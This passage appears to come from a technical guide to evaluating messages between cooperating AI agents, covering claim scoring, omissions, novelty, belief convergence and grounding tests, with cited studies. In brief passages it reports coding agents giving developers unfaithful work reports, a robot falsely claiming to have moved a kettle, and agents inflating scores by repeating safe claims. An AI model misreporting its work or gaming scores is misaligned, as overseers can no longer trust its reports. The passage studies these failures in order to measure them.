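The share of claims that can't be verified depends heavily on what agents are talking about. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* labels statements by people playing Werewolf, and counts a statement as neutral if the speaker's knowledge could not settle it. Among novice players, 3.8% of declarations about their own role were neutral, compared with 88.8% of accusations. A system that mostly reports positions will therefore have a far smaller unverifiable share than one that mostly discusses suspicions, regardless of how accurate either system is.

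The same benchmark shows that leaving in unverifiable statements can inflate accuracy. Language models labelled each statement as true, false or neutral. On the novice games, GPT-4o, now an old model, labelled 74.0% of all statements correctly, but only 27.6% of those that were actually true or false. Most of its overall score came from correctly labelling neutral statements.

Mixing up denominators can invalidate a comparison. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, retracts one of its findings for this reason. It had compared 122 of 178 claims for one system with 87 of 94 for another and found a highly significant difference. Both fractions looked like coverage, but the first was the share of claims that the system's own pipeline had confirmed or dropped, and the second was the share that the study's scorer had been able to settle.

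### Scoring whole messages

A message-level score measures how likely a message is to contain something false, which a receiver may want to know. This score depends on message length. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and errors are independent, a message with two claims is entirely true 64% of the time, and a message with five claims only 33% of the time. An agent that starts writing longer messages will therefore score worse even if its accuracy per claim has not changed.

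Yang, He and colleagues (2026) score whole messages in this way in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Of 435 reports in which coding agents described their work to a developer, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful could be much lower. If each report contained nine claims and errors were independent, an agent that got 5% of its claims wrong would make at least one unfaithful claim in about 37% of its reports.

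Errors also tend to cluster. The robots' 18 false claims could all be in a few messages from one episode, or each could be in a different message. The claim-level score is 80% in both cases, but the second is worse for a receiver who has to decide which messages to trust.

An evaluator can also average claim scores message by message, but must then decide how to score messages that contain no claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retested five training methods meant to make language models more accurate. One of the trained models answered many open-ended instructions with a single word, which left nothing to check. The model's precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supported, was 0.101 when the researchers scored those responses as zero and 0.781 when they excluded them. Scoring them as zero counts an empty response as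 a false one, while excluding them leaves only the few responses in which the model made a claim. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates next to the score, which would have made either figure interpretable.

### Compound claims and negation

Splitting can go too far or not far enough. For example, "B carried the red key to the study at tick 20" includes an action, a destination and a time. If B carried the key to the study at tick 18, only the time is wrong, but an evaluator that scores the sentence as one claim will mark all of it false.

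Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, propose a middle way. They represent the core of a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, here B, carried and the red key, and attach details such as time and place as separate qualifiers. The core and each qualifier count as one unit:

score = supported units ÷ total units.

The sentence about B has three units, two of them correct, so it scores 2/3. On 157 short biographies written by ChatGPT, this method's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.090 for a method that keeps details inside the claim. The human scores were also the share of small, separate facts that were correct, so the comparison somewhat favours methods that split text finely.

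Partial credit makes less sense when the wrong detail is the reason for the message. If A tells B "I left the red key in the study" and the key is in the kitchen, the message is of little use to B, even though A did leave the key somewhere. When agents tell each other where things are, place should probably count as part of the claim, and so should time if the receiver has to act on it. The evaluator can still record which part was wrong, as QUACK does with its "wrong room" verdict.

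Some sentences should not be split. "The key is in the kitchen or the study" is one claim, and it is true if the key is in either room. Splitting it into two claims makes one of them false and penalises an honest statement of uncertainty. Splitting can also reward an agent for asserting every possibility. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text which asserts both that a coin lands heads and that it lands tails. Scoring the two claims separately gives the text 50%. The CORE method instead selects the combined claim, which is impossible, and gives the text zero.

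Extractors also make ordinary mistakes. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports a check of 50 sets of claims extracted from medical answers. The extractor had split one fact into redundant claims in 12 sets, merged several facts into one claim in 8, and added a claim that the answer did not contain in 3. The paper treats the added claims as a minor problem because its verifier marks them as unsupported. But when an evaluator is scoring an agent, the agent then loses points for something it never wrote. Evaluators can prevent this by checking every extracted claim against the message before checking it against the world.

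Negation needs its own field in the claim, because an extractor that drops the word "not" reverses the verdict. Verifiers built on language models can also misread negation. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a small verifier and found that confusion over negation or time was one of its five main categories of error. A program that compares a room name and a yes-or-no field with a log avoids this problem.

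The wording of a negative claim also determines how much of the record the evaluator has to search. "I didn't see a key in the bathroom" is about A's observations, "There is no key in the bathroom" is about the house, and "I never went into the study" requires checking every tick so far. A complete log can settle all three, but in an incomplete log, a missing entry may only mean that nothing was being recorded. Yang and colleagues apply a similar rule to coding agents, where the lack of a test alone does not make a claim unfaithful.

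### Near misses and duplicates

A claimed it had been in the hall since leaving the kitchen, which was true for 25 of the 28 ticks. Under the working definition, this claim does not match the record, so the score was 3/4, or 75%. Half credit for the claim would raise the score to 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. But half credit would treat an agent that left the hall for three ticks the same as one that was there for only three, so the fraction of correct ticks is also worth storing.

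Agents can inflate their scores by repeating the claims they are surest of. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human" ten times would score perfectly. To prevent this, they keep only a set of claims in which none follows from another. If a message said both "the red key is in the kitchen" and "there is a key in the kitchen", only the first would count.

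The extractor can create duplicates too. *TriQua* may split a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies while playing for Corinthians into two facts that each include the club. That makes four units for three pieces of information, unless the program merges the two mentions of the club. Extraction also varies between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran the same extractor twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. QUACK stores each list once and reuses it, which at least keeps the denominator the same when someone repeats the analysis.

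Two identical sentences in agents' messages can make different claims. "The red key is in the kitchen" is true at tick 15 and false at tick 25. Yang and colleagues therefore merge repeated statements only if they assert the same thing about the same state, and they keep a link to every occurrence. These links let an evaluator choose how to count repetitions. A repeated falsehood should count once when measuring how many separate errors agent A made, but each repetition to a new reader should count when measuring how often receivers encountered false information.

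### Omissions

None of these scores falls when an agent leaves something out. Suppose agent A has seen the red key in the kitchen and found the bathroom empty, but writes only "The bathroom is empty." The message is 100% accurate, but it omits the key's location, which is the one thing agent B needs.

To detect this, the evaluator needs a list of what the message should have contained. Recall is the share of that list that the message covers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its lists from source documents and weights each fact by relevance and salience, so missing an important fact lowers recall more than missing a trivial one. In a simulator, the sender's observation record can serve as the source document. If the evaluator gives the key a weight of 3 and the empty bathroom a weight of 1, A's recall is 1/4.

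The weights and the length of the list are judgement calls that affect the result. Some factuality scores use a target number of facts for a complete answer instead of a list. Amatya and colleagues found that changing this target could shift a combined score of precision and recall by more than 0.1 on identical responses. With two robots and two keys, the evaluator can avoid most of the arbitrariness by deciding before the run which facts the receiver needs to finish the task, and counting only those.

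## Measuring whether a message tells the receiver anything new

Recall compares a message with the facts the receiver needs, but doesn't account for what the receiver already knows. If A and B have just searched the hall together and A writes "There is no key in the hall", the message is true and A's observation record supports it, but B learns nothing from it.

*PACE* (2026) proves a limit on what such messages can do. Suppose several agents have to work out an answer Y. They all hold some shared evidence, and each may also hold private evidence. Mutual information, written I, is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

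I(Y; messages | shared evidence) ≤ I(Y; private evidence | shared evidence).

As with the blue key that neither robot had seen, messages can only pass on evidence that some agent already holds. If nobody holds private evidence about the answer, the right-hand side is zero. A message could still help a receiver notice something it overlooked in its own record, but this improves the receiver's reasoning without giving it new evidence. When agents do hold private evidence, they benefit only if they send it and interpret it correctly.

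To measure novelty, an evaluator therefore needs the receiver's observation record as well as the sender's.

### Sorting everything a message mentions

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compare the two records in their study of two household robots. The tasks come from a benchmark introduced in *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025). In one, the robots must put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. One robot has four legs and the other is a humanoid, and only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. Each robot keeps its own map of rooms, furniture and objects, which grows as it explores.

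Call the sender robot 1 and the receiver robot 2. V₁ and V₂ are their observation sets, and W₁ and W₂ are their belief sets, which add hearsay from the other robot. A program finds the mentions in a message, M, by searching for the simulator's own names, such as "toy_pineapple_0". It then sorts each mention into one of four groups:

| Group | Who has seen it | What the mention does |
|---|---|---|
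| Both | Sender and receiver | Refers to common ground |
| Sender only | Sender | Passes on something new |
| Receiver only | Receiver | Refers to something the sender has not seen |
| Neither | Nobody | Predicts, plans or invents |

Information novelty is the share of mentions in the "sender only" group:

novelty = |M ∩ (V₁ ∖ V₂)| ÷ |M|,

where V₁ ∖ V₂ means everything in V₁ that is not in V₂.

Suppose A has seen the hall, the kitchen, the red key and the bathroom, while B has seen only the hall and the study. A writes, "The red key is in the kitchen and the blue key is in the bedroom." The message mentions four things. Only A has seen the red key and the kitchen, and neither robot has seen the blue key or the bedroom, so the novelty is 2/4, or 0.5. If B carries the red key from the kitchen to the study before A writes, both robots have seen the key and the kitchen, and the same sentence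 scores 0/4.

### Measuring whether the robots' beliefs converge

Novelty describes a single message. To find out whether a whole conversation leaves the robots with more similar pictures of the house, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür divide the number of things in both robots' sets by the number in at least one:

observation convergence = |V₁ ∩ V₂| ÷ |V₁ ∪ V₂|

belief convergence = |W₁ ∩ W₂| ÷ |W₁ ∪ W₂|

alignment gap = belief convergence − observation convergence

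The gap is zero if the robots never exchange messages. In the example, before B enters the kitchen, the robots have seen five things between them and have only the hall in common, so observation convergence is 1/5. A's message adds four things to B's belief set. The belief sets now share three things out of seven, so belief convergence is 0.43 and the alignment gap is +0.23. Without the two things that neither robot has seen, belief convergence would be 3/5 and the gap +0.40.

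Another score, belief-sensitive messaging, measures whether a sender picks out what its partner lacks:

belief-sensitive messaging = (share of mentions that only the sender has seen) − (share of everything the sender has seen that is new to the receiver).

Three of the four things A has seen are new to B, so a random choice among them would be new 75% of the time. Only two of A's four mentions are things A has seen and B has not, so A scores 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür read a negative score as a preference for common ground, but A mentioned no common ground. Its score is negative because the other two mentions are things neither agent had seen, and leaving them out gives 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. The published formula includes such mentions, although the study's own accuracy check assumes that only the ratio of "sender only" to "both" matters. An evaluator who uses this score should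 explicitly exclude the "neither" group.

### What the household robots told each other

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared silent robots with robots that could talk, either by using a planning step to send a message ("costed" messages) or by attaching a message to any action ("free" messages). The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are below, with convergence measured at the end of each episode.

| | Silent | Costed messages | Free messages |
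|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decisions with the same action on the same target | 0.941 | 0.015 | 0.224 |
| Tasks completed | 0.706 | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| Messages per episode | 0 | 3.76 | 13.35 |
| Observation convergence | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Belief convergence | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Alignment gap | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Alignment gap without "neither" mentions | 0 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Belief-sensitive messaging | – | −0.085 | −0.232 |

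Observation convergence was highest among the silent robots, probably because they kept duplicating each other's actions and so saw the same things. A high value can therefore indicate wasted effort, and a lower one may only mean that the robots divided up the house.

The mentions divide as follows:

| Group | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Sender only | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
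| Receiver only | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |
| Total | 511 | 375 |

Each robot also labelled its messages by purpose. When each message used up an action, plans scored −0.155 on belief-sensitive messaging and status reports scored almost exactly zero. When messages were free, the robots had less reason to avoid repeating themselves, and the score for status reports fell to −0.194 because they kept sending nearly identical updates. Prompting the robots to talk more lowered success further, to 0.471 when messages used up an action and 0.392 when they were free.

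### Weaknesses of the measure

The signs of −0.15 and +0.19 follow largely from the definitions, although Dongre and Hakkani-Tür interpret the change between them as evidence that mentions of unseen things cancelled the benefit of the rest. When a sender mentions something that only it has seen, the thing enters the receiver's belief set and matches the sender's, so belief convergence can only rise. When a sender mentions something neither robot has seen, it enters the receiver's belief set but not the sender's, because belief sets grow only through messages received. This counts as a disagreement, even though the sender presumably believes in what it mentioned. If the receiver then repeats the mention, the sets match again and belief convergence rises, even if the thing doesn't exist.

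The sizes of the gaps are informative, but they don't track task success. The gap was closer to zero when messages were free than when they had a cost, yet the robots completed fewer tasks with free messages.

The "neither" group is also too broad. A task instruction names objects before anyone has found them, so a robot that writes "I'll look for the lamp in the bedroom" mentions two unseen things without inventing either. Some entries in the group seem to be errors. In the toy pineapple task, one robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a kitchen counter and told its partner to place the toy food beside it. Of the four things mentioned (the pineapple, the counter, the kitchen and the toy food), the scoring put two under "neither", and at least one of those must be something the robot had just used. The scoring relies on the latest saved snapshot of each robot's map, so an outdated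 snapshot may be the cause. This pair completed the whole task, while silent robots completed a third of it. An evaluator can avoid these problems by logging every observation as it happens and separating plans from statements of fact before counting unseen mentions.

Searching for simulator names misses ordinary phrases such as "the lamp". To estimate how many references the search missed, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extract references from 60 messages. The model found 206, while the search had found 63. The search caught 73% of the model's references in costed messages and 15% in free messages, though the sample included only 11 costed messages. The low rate for free messages probably explains why that condition has fewer total mentions despite having about 3.5 times as many messages. Most of the missed references belonged under "neither". Adding them lowered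 novelty in the sample of free messages from 0.130 to 0.046 but barely changed it for costed messages.

Mentions also don't show what a message asserts. In one episode with free messages, a robot's first message falsely reported that it had moved an electric kettle to the entryway. Its partner soon confirmed the step, and the pair completed none of the task, whereas silent robots had completed 83% of it. Even perfect sorting of "kettle" and "entryway" would not have identified the report as false, so an evaluator also needs to judge whether each claim is true.

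The method is more useful than the rates, partly because the sample is small. The paper reports 80 episodes for the success rates above, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives a rate of 0.706, and all the published rates match whole numbers of successes out of 51.

The finding that talking lowers success doesn't hold for every model either. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) added messages to the same benchmark and tested four open models. When each robot could choose to talk instead of acting, success fell from 0.62 to 0.49 with LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.73 to 0.70 with LLaMA-3.1-70B. It was almost unchanged with Gemma-3-12B and rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with Qwen-3-14B. Training Qwen-3-14B on successful episodes, with rules the model had drawn from past failures, raised its success to 0.74.

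### Repetition, updates and private names

The novelty formula subtracts what the receiver has seen, but not what it has been told. If A tells B about the red key three times before B reaches the kitchen, all three mentions count as new. Replacing V₂ with W₂ fixes this, but the formula still misses new facts about things the receiver has already seen, which is a worse problem. Suppose both robots have seen the red key, the kitchen and the study, and B then moves the key from the kitchen to the study while A is elsewhere. If B tells A "The red key is in the study now", the message has zero novelty because A has already seen the key and the study, even though A may need the information.

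Comparing claims instead of mentions solves both problems. *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026) does this for human debates and community meetings. A language model splits each remark into claims and compares them with a running record of the discussion. A claim that repeats an earlier one changes nothing, a more specific claim refines the record, and a contradictory claim replaces the old entry. People rated the remarks in 80 excerpts for how much they advanced the discussion. The number of claims a remark updated tracked these ratings more consistently than simple measures such as its length.

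Two details would need to change for agents' messages. The record compares a claim only with the same speaker's earlier claims, so B repeating A's claim would count as an addition. A novelty score should compare each claim with everything the receiver has seen or read. The extractor also removes hedges, turning "maybe the transport cost is too high" into "the transport cost is too high". That makes claims easier to compare, but an evaluator should not reuse the stripped versions to score truth or certainty.

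Chen and colleagues found that relevance mattered as well as novelty, and that together they explained most of the variation in the ratings. The robots' formula could give "There are eleven spoons in the kitchen drawer" a perfect 1.0 even when B is searching for a key.

Removing repetition can improve results as well as scores. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that forwards only the evidence sentences a receiver lacks and cancels repeated copies. Accuracy rose and the agents processed less text. Filters that only shortened messages did not produce the same gain. Forwarding the sender's own sentence instead of the original evidence lowered accuracy, because that sentence carried the sender's preferred answer.

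A message can also contain new information that the receiver can't interpret. If A writes "The blue key is in D2", where D2 is A's private label for a drawer, the mention counts as new, but B doesn't know where to look. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, test for this in agents' replies to people who requested work from them. A language model is given only what the requester has seen. It writes the questions the requester would need answered to understand the reply, then tries to answer each by quoting the reply or the earlier conversation. In one example, a reply by Claude Opus 5 cited a finding from "R07", a label for a paper that the requester had never seen.

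Of 480 replies from eight recent models, 54% failed because they contained such a gap, did not answer the request or were in the wrong language. The rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use failed 70% of the time, perhaps because the agent had built up more material and more of its own labels. Listing explicit requirements for the reply reduced failures from 52% to 43% in a separate comparison, and having another model rewrite the reply reduced them to 36%. For messages between agents, the same test would use the receiver's observation record and past messages as the context.

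### When two truthful reports tell the pair nothing

A message can give the receiver new, understandable information but leave out what it needs. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents features to add to the same software. Messaging significantly reduced clashes between the two agents' edits for most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no model completed significantly more tasks. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

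Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show that a message format can lose the information a team needs even if every report is truthful. In their example, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type was delivered. Each agent, seeing only its own part, puts the chance of a match at 50%. If both report "50%", each report is correct and supported, but neither agent learns anything new. If they name the connector types instead, they can tell whether the connectors match.

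The same could happen to the two robots. Suppose A has read which key opens the front door, and B is holding one of the two keys but doesn't know which one the door takes. "There's a 50% chance we have the right key" is a reasonable report from either of them, but "The door takes the red key" lets B act.

Chu and Shen measure how much a format loses by using log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A certain and correct forecast costs 0, and a 50% forecast costs log 2, or about 0.693. The lowest average log loss that anyone can achieve with given information equals the uncertainty that remains, written H. Let Y be the answer, S what all the agents know, U their private observations, and P the exactly correct probabilities they would report. Then

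reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

The reporting loss is the information about the answer that the observations contain and the reports leave out. For the connectors, the uncertainty about the answer is log 2 given the reports and zero given the observations, so the reporting loss is log 2, which is all the information the observations contained about the answer.

Reporting probabilities does not always lose information. If two robots have separate sensors that are each right 70% of the time, both states were equally likely beforehand, and both robots report a 70% chance of a fault, the odds multiply: 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4, or about an 84% chance. This works because the sensors' errors are independent once the true state is fixed. If n agents have also seen some shared evidence, each report already includes it, so the combination has to subtract the repeats:

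log-odds given everything = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds given the shared evidence alone.

In a test with three sensors and a shared inspection, this rule gave the exact answer in all 32 possible cases. Its log loss was 0.440, compared with 0.514 for averaging the reports and 0.560 for adding their log-odds without the correction.

A fuller version of the connector task added requirements for capacity and temperature. When the agents reported probabilities and the same rule combined them, the result was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed procedure instead forwarded the specifications to a language model, the model's answer was right in all 60. All three models tested gave this result. The two Qwen models reported exactly correct probabilities, so the format caused the difference.

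The score of 44 out of 60, or 73%, is barely better than what is possible with no communication at all. Under the task's rules, 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time. The probability reports did contain some information, though accuracy alone would barely show it. Their log loss was 0.479, which is better than the roughly 0.6 that comes from always giving the base rate.

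Chu and Shen also tested the formula's predictions on nine versions of another sensor task, with reporting losses from zero to 0.693. With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty for exchanging probabilities instead of facts was within 0.020 of the predicted loss in every version. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more because it made mistakes in both estimating probabilities and reading the full facts.

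### Sufficiency, selection and utilisation

Chu and Shen distinguish three possible reasons a team can get the answer wrong even when its members together have enough evidence: the message format may be unable to carry what the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender may not choose the relevant facts (selection), or the receiver may not use them correctly (utilisation). The household robots' novelty score measures only part of selection.

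An evaluator can look for the cause of a wrong answer by checking what the receiver was sent and running it again with all the evidence. Chu and Shen did this for the connector task when agents took turns choosing facts to send. Qwen3.5-27B answered 53 of the 60 cases correctly. In all seven failures, the final reader had not received a fact listed as necessary, and the same model answered all seven correctly when given every fact. The first sender had a tight length limit and guidance to send at most two facts, although three were relevant, so the rules of the exchange partly caused the failures.

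Choosing what to send is harder when the sender doesn't know what the receiver wants. In a lookup task, one agent holds an error code and another holds a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. With a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text), when the manual holder sent as many entries as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were correct. The needed entry was among those sent in only 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were guesses. When the other agent sent its code first, all 100 answers were correct. Similarly, robot B could ask "Where is the blue key?" instead of leaving A to list everything it has seen.

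Asking first isn't always necessary. A compact code for the whole manual also fitted within the limit, and with it all answers in a sample of 50 cases were correct. Asking can also fail, as it did when Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from a different family, didn't pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. The final reader answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where it received both the error code and the right entry.

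Poor selection also appears in less artificial tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents on decisions where the shared facts pointed to a wrong option and facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. In one task, the group had to choose an evacuation site, and only one agent knew that a dam was about to release water. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

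The groups could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of these tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 3.7% of the time. When each agent's first message automatically included everything it knew, they were right 92.6% of the time. Telling the agents to share everything was much less effective, and in a separate test on three tasks, groups told to do so were right 46.7% of the time. Asking each agent to state one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong worked better, raising accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80.0%. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the comparison between ordinary messages and full disclosure can be made with any model.

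Full disclosure can also fail if the receiver has a lot to decode. When Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact code, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, even though every answer was in the message. With the same prompts and eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25 correctly.

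## Testing whether the message changes when the state changes

A sensible default, like A's guess about the blue key, can get a high score. Suppose the red key is in the kitchen in 80% of a test's episodes. An agent that writes "The red key is in the kitchen" every time has a grounding accuracy of 80% against the world state, even though nothing in the house affects its message.

### The shuffled baseline

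An evaluator can measure how much of a score comes from guessing the usual state by pairing each message with the state from a different episode and scoring it again. This second score is the shuffled baseline. For the agent that always writes "kitchen", the baseline is also 80%, because the key is in the kitchen in 80% of episodes.

Now take an agent that also scores 80%, but in a test where the key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Its message from one episode matches the state of another only 25% of the time. The corrected score expresses the rise above the baseline as a share of the largest possible rise:

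corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

The agent that always writes "kitchen" gets (0.80 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0. The agent with four equally likely rooms gets (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.73. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators, has the same form.

A single shuffle of a small test can give misleading results, so averaging over many shuffles is better. The episodes also need to be comparable. In a house without a study, "The red key is in the study" is always false, so shuffling across different houses lowers the baseline and makes the agent look better than it is. If the task instruction contains a hint about the key's location, the evaluator should shuffle only among episodes with the same instruction.

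When the key is almost always in the kitchen, the baseline approaches 100% and the corrected score depends on a few episodes. Spreading the key more evenly across the rooms fixes this. If the episodes already exist, the evaluator can report accuracy separately for those in which the key was in another room. An agent that always writes "kitchen" scores zero on these.

### Mutual information between message and state

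The corrected score takes each message literally. Mutual information, used earlier to limit what messages can pass on, also credits a message that a reader could use only after working out the sender's code. Write M for the message and S for the state. Let p(m, s) be the share of episodes in which message m occurs with state s, and let p(m) and p(s) be the shares for each separately. Then

I(M; S) = Σ p(m, s) log₂ [p(m, s) ÷ (p(m) p(s))],

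where the sum runs over every combination of message and state. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if messages had nothing to do with states. The unit is the bit, and a perfect report of one room out of four equally likely ones carries 2 bits.

Suppose an agent consistently swaps the names of the rooms, writing "bathroom" whenever the key is in the kitchen and "kitchen" whenever it is in the study. Every message is false, but the mutual information is still the full 2 bits, because anyone who knew the code could find the key every time.

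| Agent | Accuracy | Shuffled baseline | Corrected score | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "kitchen"; key there in 80% of episodes | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Right 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly; four equally likely rooms | 80% | 25% | 0.73 | 0.96 bits |
| Swaps every room name; four equally likely rooms | 0% | 25% | −0.33 | 2 bits |

*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) treats two ways of communicating as equivalent if a one-to-one relabelling of the messages turns one into the other. Mutual information is the same for both. This suits invented codes, whose words have no prior meaning, but B reads English and would go to the wrong room if the messages were relabelled. An evaluator therefore needs to measure accuracy as well.

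Counting combinations works only if messages repeat. If an agent words every message differently, each message occurs in one episode and appears to identify the state perfectly, even if the text is random. It is safer to count the extracted claim, here the room that the message names. Coincidences also inflate the figure in small samples, so the evaluator should calculate it for shuffled pairs too and subtract the result. (*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) applies the same kind of count to messages and actions, which is a different question.)

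He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, avoid counting altogether. They study pairs of language models in which one reads a long document and writes a summary, and the other answers a question from the summary. For each summary z, a language model calculates how probable the text is given the document x that the writer read, and how probable it is on average over all N documents in the sample:

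estimate = average of [log p(z | x) − log (mean of p(z | x′) over all N documents x′)].

This is a shuffled baseline expressed in probabilities. For the two robots, A's observation records would take the place of the documents.

Because x is itself one of the N documents, the mean can't fall below p(z | x) ÷ N, so the estimate can't exceed log N. With 100 episodes, the limit is about 6.6 bits, however detailed the messages are. On a set of clinical records, the estimates for the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 writers levelled off, and at that point the measure can't distinguish good writers from better ones. Small samples sometimes produced slightly negative estimates, which He and colleagues set to zero. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters could give high probabilities to nonsense, so most calculations used a larger model from a different family.

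The estimate doesn't detect falsehoods either. A wrong date in an otherwise recognisable account of a patient would barely reduce the mutual information. In 36.3% of the writers' errors, the summary contained an incorrect answer.

### Decoding the state from messages

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the state from the messages alone, then test it on new episodes. If it is more accurate than always guessing the most common state, the messages carry information about the state.

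Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* with agents that had invented their own code. In a version of the video game Pong, two agents that couldn't see each other had to stop two balls from hitting a wall. They exchanged messages of one to three symbols. The researchers guessed that the messages were about the agents' relative positions, so they trained a classifier to predict which agent was higher on the screen. They used only moments when changing an incoming message noticeably affected the receiver.

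The classifier was right about 70% of the time from both agents' messages alone, and about 90% of the time from one agent's full observations, which included the messages. If each agent is higher half the time, the corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.80. In a second game, the agents had to collect targets before the targets disappeared, and the classifier predicted which target each agent would be moving towards five steps later. With messages of up to three symbols, it was right about 79% of the time from messages alone and 95% from full observations.

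The gap between 70% and 90% is hard to interpret. A message may mean something only in combination with what the agent sees, as the word "mine" does. Or the observations alone may be enough to predict the answer, since an agent close to one ball can expect its partner to be near the other. Wolff and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely, because they had selected moments when the agents depended on messages. A third classifier, given the observations without the messages, would help separate the two.

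A symbol can also mean different things in different situations. In *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) use "context-independence" to describe symbols that keep the same meaning across situations, and measure it by aligning symbols with concepts across many messages. For the robots, "kitchen" should refer to the same room whether A is writing about the red key or the blue one.

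If the evaluator has no record of the state, the receiver's behaviour offers some evidence. Cope and McBurney describe a listener that moves across a grid towards a goal only the speaker can see. Assuming the listener never wastes a move, each route it takes after a given message rules out some goals, and enough routes narrow down what the message means. This is a strong assumption for language models, which may wander or ignore the message.

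When messages are in English, a classifier is most useful alongside a literal reading. If the classifier can predict the key's room from the messages 95% of the time but only 60% of their literal claims are true, the messages contain information that an ordinary reader would miss. Language drift is one likely cause.

### Paired-state tests

Shuffling, mutual information and decoding all measure the association between messages and states, which can arise even if the agent never looked at the state. For example, B may have told A where the key was, or the instruction may have revealed it. A paired-state test changes the state and checks whether the message changes too.

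Suppose A walks through the hall, checks the bathroom, sees the red key in the kitchen and writes, "The red key is in the kitchen. The bathroom is empty." The test then goes as follows:

1. Save the episode at the moment before A writes.
2. Change one fact that A could see. Here, put the red key on the hall table instead of in the kitchen.
3. Update everything in A's input that depends on the fact, including earlier images and text summaries. Leave the rest alone.
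4. Have A write the message again.
5. Extract the claims from both messages. Check that the claim about the red key now names the hall and that the claim about the bathroom has not changed.
6. Repeat with other facts and other episodes.

Some other claims should change too, such as "There is nothing in the hall", which would become false. The evaluator should therefore list in advance which claims depend on the altered fact. Messages that don't mention the key need their own category, because omitting it is neither correct nor incorrect.

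A pair should count as correct only if the target claim is right in both states. An agent that always writes "kitchen" is right in one of the two states, so it scores 50% on single messages but zero on pairs. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses this scoring rule in a spatial reasoning benchmark, but keeps the scene fixed and varies the claim the model has to judge.

Zhang and Lu's results also show that a model can report a state correctly and still fail to use it. Qwen3.5-9B correctly reported the starting state in 100 of 160 test sequences, but in 50 of those it could not work out what a described change would do to that state. When given the starting state in words, it got all 50 right. The 27B version had this problem in only 11 of 96 sequences. Agent A might similarly pass every paired-state test and then search the wrong room.

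The converse control is to change a fact that A cannot see. If the evaluator moves the blue key from the bedroom to the bathroom after A has checked the bathroom, A's message should stay the same. A's claim about the red key should also stay the same if B moves that key after A has left, even though the claim becomes false. If A's messages do respond to hidden changes, A is getting information it shouldn't have, perhaps from an object list in the prompt that includes unseen rooms. Comparing A's inputs with and without the change, word for word and pixel for pixel, is a quick way to find the source.

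Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, train two small agents from scratch. Each agent sees only its own state and can send one of a few symbols. They change the sender's state and then its partner's, keeping everything else fixed, and compare the sender's most frequent message each time. They also compare the mutual information between the messages and each agent's state. They find that the messages are mainly about the sender.

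### Random variation and unnatural states

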